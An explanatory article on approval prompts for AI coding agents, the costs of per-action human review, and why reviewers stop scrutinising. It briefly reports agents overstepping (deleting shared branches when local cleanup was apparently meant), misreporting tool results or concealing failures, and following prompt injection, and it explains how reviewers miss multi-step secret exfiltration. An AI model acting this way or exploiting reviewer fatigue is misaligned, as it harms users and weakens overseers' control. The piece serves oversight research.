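# Approval fatigue and the economic pressure to remove human review of each AI action

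## What is per-action approval, and what is approval fatigue?

Per-action approval is a safety rule that requires a person to allow each action an AI agent takes before it runs. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each use of a tool is one action. The request the person answers is an approval prompt, and approval fatigue is the decline in that person's scrutiny as they answer many prompts. Per-action approval is a strict form of keeping a "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as people actively taking part in a system's operation, for instance by checking its output or making decisions.

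The rule is easiest to see in coding agents, because a coding agent on a developer's computer can run almost any command the developer could.

### One task from request to finished change

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the job might take six steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Longer jobs take dozens of steps. The language model inside the agent picks each step after seeing the result of the previous one, so nobody has a full list of the actions when the work starts.

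In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer for approval before most edits, commands and network access, but it reads and searches without a prompt. During a fix, the developer gets one prompt for the first test run, one for the edit (more if the fix touches several files) and one when the tests run again.

The prompt for the test run is short. Anthropic's documentation has an example with a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`), a line stating that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" There are four possible answers:

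- "Yes" runs the command once. The output goes back to the model, which picks the next step.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs the command and also saves an allow rule, a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers every command that begins with those words, in this session and in later ones on the same project.
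- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and hands most later decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.
- "No" blocks the command. If the developer types a reason, the model receives it and carries on working. Without a reason, the agent normally stops and waits.

Two of the four answers remove later prompts, so a user tired of interruptions can prevent many of them by choosing one of those answers. A developer who picked the second answer at the first step would not be asked for approval when the tests ran again.

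The program around the model enforces all this. Telling the model to be careful may change what it attempts, but not what the program allows.

An approval prompt shows the user an action, but the user may need information from elsewhere to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new difficulty of agent approval compared with older permission screens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and nothing in the delete command would settle that. Anthropic attributes this case to overeagerness. Agents can also make honest mistakes about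 what a command will affect, pursue goals of their own, or follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

Agents differ in when they stop to ask for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its actions can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and it asks for approval when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The ratio depends on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

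Both products also have a bypass mode that switches off approval prompts, though Claude Code keeps a few exceptions, such as for commands that would delete critical folders. In Codex, the full-access setting also removes the sandbox. Most Claude Code users no longer start in manual mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and its current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

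### Other ways of checking an agent's work

People who use agents rarely depend on one check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some set limits beforehand, some followed the work as it happened, and some reviewed the result. The amount of oversight changed with risk, trust and time pressure. These checks and per-action approval catch different problems, though they are easy to confuse.

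Plan approval, like per-action approval, comes before the work, but one decision covers many actions that nobody has yet seen in their final form. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts. The user then chooses whether to approve each edit as well. People seem to engage with plans, since users reject 39% of them, far more often than they reject single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that gap probably has little to do with safety, because a developer may reject a plan simply to get a different design.

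Code review covers only the finished change, so it cannot show actions that left no trace in the code. Many dangerous actions leave none, such as running a command that deletes data or reading a file that exposes a password. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they reviewed code and approved actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the comparison gives a reason to doubt that careful code reviewers are also careful approvers.

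When a person watches the agent's output instead of approving each action, the agent goes ahead unless that person steps in. They can press a key to cancel the running action, but a deletion may finish before they react. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched and intervened when needed.

Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Auditing means reviewing records of actions after they happen. OpenAI (2026) says that Codex exports logs of user requests, approval decisions and results, which its security team consults when a security tool reports that the agent did something unusual. An audit can explain a bad action and help prevent the next one, but the action may not be reversible. Claude Code saves snapshots of files before editing them so that users can undo bad edits, but the snapshots do not cover changes to a remote database or a live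 website. Unlike a later review, a check beforehand can stop those changes from being made.

### The four outcomes of a check

When a person or an automated reviewer checks an agent's action, there are four possible outcomes. Stopping a dangerous action is a catch, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct pass. How often each occurs depends partly on the reviewer and partly on prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous.

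The numbers in this table are invented. A developer answers 1,000 prompts, of which 10 concern dangerous actions, so prevalence is 1%.

| | Developer denies | Developer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 6 (catches) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 20 (false alarms) | 970 (correct passes) | 990 |
| All prompts | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The developer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The approval rate is 97.4%. A flawless reviewer would have approved more prompts than this developer did, 990 of them, or 99%. Somebody who clicked "Yes" a thousand times without reading would have been right 99% of the time and caught nothing. One can therefore infer very little about a catch rate from an approval rate without knowing the prevalence. This applies to the approval rates of 93% and 97% that Anthropic has published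 for Claude Code.

"False alarm" can also apply one step earlier, to a prompt about a harmless action, raised by the rule that decides when to stop the agent. By that definition, 990 of the 1,000 prompts in the table were false alarms.

Prevalence depends on the prompting rule as well as on the agent. Suppose the developer adds allow rules that cover half of the harmless actions. The agent is as dangerous as before, but 505 prompts remain and 10 of them still matter, so prevalence has roughly doubled to 2%. If the allow rules are too broad, they will also let some of those 10 actions through without review.

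### Approval fatigue and alert fatigue

The term "approval fatigue" implies that the same person scrutinizes a prompt less after answering hundreds than after answering five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two imaginary guards for one coding agent. One guard stops the agent five times, and the reviewer reads each request. The other stops it for hundreds of routine actions, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer is clicking by habit and approves a malicious one. The second guard produces a worse result even though it requests more oversight. The example is hypothetical and assumes that reviewers behave this way, which only experiments and usage records can establish.

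Quick approval can have causes other than fatigue. A developer may recognise a harmless command at a glance. Trębacz and colleagues note that users may also lack the expertise to understand what they are approving, in which case they would review the first prompt of the day no better than the last. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is pursuing their own goal while also overseeing the agent, so their attention can be limited from the start.

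Alert fatigue is an older, related problem in which people respond less to warnings as they receive many of them, most of little value. It affects hospital staff who receive drug-safety alerts and security teams who receive alerts from monitoring systems. Evidence from those fields is relevant to AI agents because the conditions look similar, with a steady stream of signals, few of which indicate real danger.

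Approving an action carelessly differs from ignoring an alert because the approval authorises the action. When a developer clicks "Yes" without reading, the command runs because of the click. A security analyst who never opens an alert about a strange login has not caused the login, which had already happened. Some hospital alerts fall in between, because a doctor must dismiss them before an order can go ahead. But the doctor chose the drug before the alert appeared, while the developer may be seeing the command for the first time.

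Work can continue while an alert goes unopened, but an unanswered approval prompt stops the agent until someone returns to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* singled this out as the drawback of the old default, since users could not start a large task and walk away. This gives people a reason to approve prompts quickly that they don't have when alerts pile up.

### Where the rule came from, and when it became a complaint

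Earlier coding assistants only suggested code, and a person had to run it. When agents began to run commands themselves, developers added approval prompts so that a person could still check commands before they ran. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes such prompts as the de facto safety response across agent frameworks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing an agent before release could not replace this review, because no one can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible system might take, so somebody has to judge the actions as they come.

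AI companies were calling approval fatigue a problem by October 2025, when Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constantly clicking "approve" slows development and can lead to "approval fatigue", which makes development less safe. Trębacz and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in April 2026, listed "reviewer fatigue" among the ways approval friction harms security. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

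Anthropic's 2025 post and OpenAI's 2026 post each presented a feature that reduces the number of approval prompts, so both companies had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of per-action approval. Mitchell and colleagues, who were not selling such a feature, make the same complaint. They want developers and employers to give human reviewers better support, including deliberate points of friction that make people stop and think.

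That disagreement depends on what burden the check places on the people and companies that use it, and on whether that burden leads to its removal before anyone has shown that something else protects them equally well.

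## What does approving every action cost?

An approval prompt may take only seconds to answer, but it can make the person lose their place in other work, and the agent does nothing until they respond. Someone who runs several agents also reaches a limit when the prompts take up all of their attention. This table gives a formula for each of these effects and the state of the evidence.

| Cost | Formula | Evidence |
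|---|---|---|
| Reading and deciding | prompts × time to decide on one | Rough, from an experiment with lay people |
| Resuming other work | prompts that interrupt other work × time to get back into it | A guess, based on research into other interruptions |
| Idle agent time | prompts × (time until the person turns to the prompt + time to decide) | Measured for human input in general, but not for approval prompts alone |
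| Limit on agents per person | (time an agent runs unattended + time per intervention) / time per intervention | Developed for robots, and a guess for coding agents |

These amounts cannot simply be added up, because reading and resuming take a person's time, idle time is the software's, and the last row is a number of agents. Reducing one amount can also increase another. For example, a developer who finishes a paragraph before answering a prompt keeps their train of thought, but the agent waits longer.

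### Reading and deciding

Participants in a 2026 experiment on catching dangerous actions took 142.1 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about 7.9 seconds each. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions contained 720 that would have needed a person's approval. At the pace of the experiment, answering them would take about an hour and a half:

720 prompts × 7.9 seconds = 5,688 seconds, or about 95 minutes

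This estimate is only illustrative. The participants were lay people judging everyday actions, while Trębacz and colleagues say the actions that need approval in Codex are often network calls and simple scripts. A developer might recognise a familiar command in 2 seconds, which would reduce the total to 24 minutes. If each command took 30 seconds to check properly, the total would be six hours. The experiment also measured how long people took, which may be less time than they needed to judge the actions well.

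The snapshot doesn't show how many people or days the 720 prompts would have been spread over. Anthropic says that developers using Claude Code are prompted to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At 7.9 seconds each, 50 prompts a day would take under 7 minutes and 300 would take about 40.

Avoiding prompts takes work too. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers who had moved to automated review for *Running auto mode in production*. One, a platform engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, described a tedious cycle of writing lists of approved commands by hand, then having the program reject commands that combined several steps. The formula for reading time does not include this upkeep.

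### Resuming interrupted work

A developer who is already watching the agent loses little more than the time it takes to read the approval prompt. A developer who has moved on to other work must stop, judge the action, and then find their place again.

The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton call the last step the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the original task. In their theory, a suspended goal fades from memory, and cues in the surroundings help people recover it. With Zachary Hambrick, they tested very short interruptions in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014). Participants had to carry out steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Both are shorter than the 7.9 seconds above.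 So a quick approval might cause a mistake in the developer's other work, which a formula that counts only time would leave out.

A much larger number comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), in which Gloria Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris found that information workers took about 25 minutes on average to return to interrupted work. But the workers spent much of that time on other tasks, so the number doesn't measure the effort of getting back into the original one. Suppose half of the 720 prompts interrupted other work. Counting 25 minutes for each would give 150 hours, which is absurd for prompts that take 95 minutes in total to answer. With a resumption lag of 15 seconds, the same 360 interruptions would add 90 minutes, about as long as it takes to answer all 720 prompts.

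Time may also be the wrong measure. In a later experiment, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that interrupted people finished their task faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. If approval prompts have the same effect, a company that measured only output could conclude that they do no harm.

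None of these researchers studied approval prompts. The 90-minute figure is based on two guesses, the share of prompts that interrupt other work and the 15 seconds lost to each interruption.

### The agent's idle time

An agent's wait includes the time before anyone notices the prompt, which can be far longer than the decision takes. If people took an average of one minute to turn to each of the 720 prompts, the agents would be idle for about 13.6 hours in total, including the 95 minutes people spent reading.

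An approval request that arrives when nobody is there can stall an agent all night. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent he started at 10 p.m. under auto mode. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes for others to review. If the agent had needed approval at 10:05, it would have waited until he next looked.

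The makers of Codex and Claude both report that automated review reduces these stops. Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Neither figure measures the hours saved, which would depend on how quickly people had been answering.

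The best data on how long agents wait for people comes from Anthropic's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the study also found agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input.

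Approval prompts probably account for only a small part of this idle time. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, so most agents there don't need a person to approve each action. They still need someone to answer questions, check results and choose the next task. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long agents wait for per-action approval, but it suggests that they can spend most of a session idle even without most approval prompts.

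It is also unclear how much idle time matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the Anthropic study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. If nobody needs a result before the afternoon, it makes little difference whether the agent finishes at 11 a.m. or noon. The delay matters much more when someone is waiting for the result, or when the agent could have finished several rounds of work overnight.

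### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers in human-robot interaction faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with one robot that works usefully for a while after each instruction and then needs its operator again. Call the unattended time N and the time per intervention I. The operator spends I out of every N + I on that robot, so it takes up this share of their attention:

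attention demand = I / (N + I)

The number of robots that would fill the operator's time completely is one divided by that share. Olsen and Goodrich call it the fan-out:

fan-out = (N + I) / I

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If each intervention takes 7.9 seconds, the fan-out would be (45 + 7.9) / 7.9, or about 6.7, so one person could keep six agents going but would have very little time for anything else. This estimate is rough because the formula calls for an average, and the 45 seconds is a median for Claude Code use in general, including sessions with few or no prompts.

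The result depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. When a person approves an action, giving the instruction takes only a keypress, but they still have to remember what that agent was doing and why. If remembering takes 15 seconds, each intervention lasts 22.9 seconds and the fan-out drops from 6.7 to about 3. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context probably contributed most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

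Choosing which agent to help is also hard when every request looks equally urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to someone who asks for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as someone with a bleeding finger. Software could rank the requests, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that a bad ranking can be worse than helping the robots in turn. For example, software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep sending the operator to one that should be abandoned because its wheel is broken.

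Longer unattended runs should let one person supervise many more agents. If auto mode lengthened the 45 seconds ninefold, to 405, the formula would give a fan-out of about 19, even with 15 seconds to regain context. Zhou, who uses auto mode for all his coding, usually has three or four sessions open. He may not want more, and one engineer's habits can't test the formula, but the gap is large enough to suspect that checking on an agent takes much longer than answering a prompt.

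Logs could help settle this. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long robots stayed active and how many one person could operate, then used the equation to calculate the effort of each interaction. If Zhou could manage at most four agents and each ran for 405 seconds at a time, each intervention would take 135 seconds of his attention, 17 times as long as an approval took in the approval experiment. The example is invented, but a company could do the same calculation with its own logs.

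### Why queues grow before the reviewer is fully busy

The fan-out formula assumes that agents need attention one at a time. In practice, two or three may stop at once and then none for a minute, so a queue can form even when the reviewer has enough time overall.

In the simplest queueing model, requests reach a single reviewer at random moments, and review times also vary at random around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review begins is:

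wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

When a reviewer is busy half the time, a request waits on average as long as one review takes. At 80% busy, the average wait is four times as long as a review, and at 95% it is nineteen times as long. For prompts that take 7.9 seconds to review, the average wait at 95% is two and a half minutes. If each review takes five minutes, as it might for a change to a company's live systems, the wait is 95 minutes. A reviewer who goes from 80% to 95% busy handles about a fifth more requests, but the average wait grows almost fivefold.

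The model best fits a shared reviewer, such as a security team that approves requests from hundreds of agents. It overestimates the wait for a developer with a few agents, because an agent waiting for approval cannot send another request. For example, a developer might have six agents that each run for an average of 45 seconds between prompts, and take an average of 7.9 seconds to answer each prompt, with both times varying at random. A version of the model for a fixed number of agents gives an average wait of about 10 seconds, while the simple formula gives about 25 for an equally busy reviewer. Even so, the six agents do only as much work as 4.3 agents that never stopped.

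A company can shorten the queue by adding reviewers, sending fewer requests to them, or getting them to decide faster. The last option is the cheapest and the most likely to reduce scrutiny.

### Does removing the prompts raise output?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This is the most direct published estimate of how much approval reduces output, but it has a serious self-selection problem. When Anthropic published the figure, customers were choosing auto mode for themselves, and developers who were already more productive, or who had more routine work to hand over, may have been more likely to switch. Anthropic describes no adjustment for this.

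The bias could be large. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company as it adopted AI coding tools. Before the early adopters started using the tools, their output of pull requests was already nearly two standard deviations above other developers'. He, Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with that same developer's earlier output. A similar comparison for auto mode would be much more informative than the 25% figure.

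Reading time probably cannot explain the whole difference. Removing prompts would raise output by 25% if they had been taking a fifth of a developer's productive time. In an eight-hour day, that is 96 minutes, or about 730 prompts at 7.9 seconds each, which is more than the dozens or hundreds that Anthropic describes. Fewer interruptions, overnight runs, extra parallel agents and self-selection could explain the rest. Measuring how much each contributed would require a trial that assigns people to auto mode at random.

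### Work that remains when the prompts are gone

Managing agents takes time even when nobody has to approve their actions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. These figures are shares of sessions, not working hours. Meta-work includes building tools to show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents, according to Wilmers and colleagues. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%, according to Hochstein.

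Much of this work exists because people cannot read everything their agents write. Hochstein reports that Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read a week's output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, where a week has only 168 hours. Someone has to decide which parts don't need to be read.

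Reviewing finished code is a separate burden from approving actions, and it has been measured much better. The number of approval prompts depends on how many actions agents take, while the amount of code review depends on how many changes agents finish. Removing the prompts doesn't reduce code review, and will increase it if agents finish more work as a result.

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and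 the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The remaining delays fit the queueing argument. After the company set its goal, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for author, month and size. These pull requests didn't go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework probably doesn't explain the delay. He and colleagues think work was piling up because AI had sped up coding while human capacity for review stayed limited.

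Other researchers have found similar strain among code reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Most of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written contributions had increased the volume they had to handle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and reports that human reviewers left fewer comments per line of code as AI use grew. AI-written pull requests were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

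Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, though this measure can miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. But its experience shows a gap in Anthropic's 25% figure, which counts the pull requests that auto-mode users ship but not the time their colleagues spend reviewing them.

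## Why do people stop reading what they approve?

Psychologists have studied attention to warnings and rare signals since the 1940s. Their experiments point to several causes besides tiredness, and more than one can operate at once. The cause matters because a break may help a tired reviewer, but not one whose prompt leaves out the fact they need.

### Attention falls over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his Clock Test, which imitated the radar display. Participants watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump, which happened about 12 times per half-hour in a two-hour watch, according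 to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

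Researchers still disagree about what changes during the watch. Many use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal: low sensitivity, meaning the person has trouble telling signals from everything else, and a strict criterion, meaning they want a lot of evidence before they report one. Klein and Feltmate found that the criterion often becomes stricter over time. They think some apparent losses of sensitivity come from flawed measurement or lapses in attention, though they don't rule out real losses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, say that the field still lacks a unified theory.

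A stricter criterion may come from experience rather than tiredness. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers expect too many signals at first, then learn how rare they are. A developer who has just seen fifty harmless prompts could adjust in the same way.

The Clock Test is more like watching an agent's output, ready to step in, than like answering prompts. A prompt requires a response, and people who answer prompts between other tasks already get breaks from reviewing. If the vigilance decrement affects approvals, the catch rate should fall as a session goes on and recover after a rest. Shorter sessions would then be the remedy, mainly for people who do little but review.

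### Rare dangers are easier to miss

How often targets appear may matter as much as how long someone has been looking for them. In the experiment behind *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people monitoring for rare targets missed 40% of them in the first block and up to 76% by the last. When targets were frequent, the miss rate fell to about 17%. Each block in the rare condition contained only two targets, so the single-block figures are rough, but the miss rate rose over time when targets were rare and fell when they were frequent.

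Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran the best-known experiment on this effect in 2005. Participants searched images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the test but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 images.

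| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". The false alarms in the group without corrections also help to explain the misses. They fell from 0.70% of tool-free images at the highest prevalence to 0.06% at the lowest. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as:

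d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With the group averages, the calculation gives:

- at 50% prevalence, d′ = 1.28 − (−2.46) = 3.74
- at 2% prevalence, d′ = 0.50 − (−3.24) = 3.74

By this measure, people could tell tools from other objects equally well in both conditions. They had become more inclined to answer "absent".

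*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report more extreme shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Approving an agent's actions may give similar feedback, since the developer clicks "Yes", the command runs and nothing visibly goes wrong.

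Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained errors in radiology, where experts look carefully at each scan for 30 to 90 seconds, and cited a study of radiologists that had found no significant effect. But Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later found one in breast cancer screening. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of cancers when cases were as rare as they normally are in the clinic, and 12% of the same cancers when cases were common.

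The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1% of an agent's prompts are dangerous, the share that would leak a password could be far smaller.

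These experiments suggest making dangerous prompts a larger share of those people see, either by filtering out harmless ones or by planting tests. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattering known targets among the ordinary trials, with feedback after each, reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one, so planting fake deletions might do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password.

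An approval system could also copy the correction key by waiting a few seconds before it runs a risky command, so the reviewer can take back a hasty "Yes". This should work for slips of the finger, but not when the reviewer never recognised the danger.

### Repeated prompts become familiar

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has encountered before. A change in the thing itself can restore the response, which distinguishes habituation from tiredness.

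Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 security warnings four times each in the same design and another 20 in four varying designs, and rated how severe each warning was. Images of ordinary software, some new that day, appeared between the warnings and let the researchers separate habituation from general fatigue.

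Responses in visual areas of the brain weakened as people saw warnings repeatedly. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. So habituation can begin long before someone has answered hundreds of prompts.

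Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing phone apps. Participants saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, far fewer than a coding agent can produce. By the end, nearly 80% of those whose warnings varied in design were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*.

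Unlike many ordinary warnings, approval prompts keep the same layout while the command inside changes, so people may not notice the change. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment in which participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately.

If habituation is the cause, reviewers will do worst on the dangerous commands that look most familiar. Designers could make a deletion look different from a routine test run, or vary the prompts over time. That should get people to look, but they would still have to work out whether the deletion is safe. Marking every harmless action as unusual would also make the marking meaningless.

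### A reliable agent gets less scrutiny

People also check less when a system has usually been right. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little, and automation bias, which is following its advice without looking for other evidence or despite evidence against it.

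Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran an experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job. This suggests people had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more.

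Developers who use agents are usually multitasking. Over-reliance would make them check less as the agent's record improved, even for the first prompt of the morning. Experience might not protect them, since Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias among experts. They concluded that simple practice did not cure complacency and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

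Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval prompt always shows the agent's choice first. For a few serious actions, a company could ask the reviewer to write down what should happen before seeing what the agent proposes, or assign the review to someone with no other task. Either would be far too expensive to do for every test run.

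It is reasonable for people to check an agent's actions somewhat less closely when it really has improved. This becomes over-reliance when they also trust it with actions that its record gives them little evidence about. For example, a thousand successful test runs are almost no evidence that an agent will choose the right database to delete.

### Handing over the work removes skill and context

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As an automated system becomes more capable, its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in, and so is least prepared when intervention is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents.

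Developers probably lose context faster than they lose skill. A developer who stops writing database code might take months to lose the ability to spot a dangerous query, but could lose track of which database the agent is using within a few minutes of turning to another task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but they lead developers to rely on the agent's account of the work instead of understanding it themselves.

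Rest would not restore lost skill or context. If reviewers have lost skill, long-term users of agents should catch fewer problems than equally experienced developers who still do the work by hand. The remedy is practice and training. If reviewers have lost context, a prompt that recaps the agent's goal and recent actions should help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of support, along with rotating people through oversight duties.

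The evidence that agents cause skill loss is still limited. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is about chatbots, essay writing or older forms of automation, and they describe the evidence on agents as emerging.

### Some prompts cannot be judged from what they show

Even an alert expert may be unable to tell from a prompt whether an action is safe, as with the command to delete "old branches". Mitchell and colleagues point out that the information a reviewer needs is often scattered among the agent's plans, tool settings and earlier results. Agents can also misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure, so a prompt's plain-language description may be wrong.

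Sometimes the danger lies in a sequence of actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes to a public file and then publishes the file. Someone who judges each step separately could approve all three.

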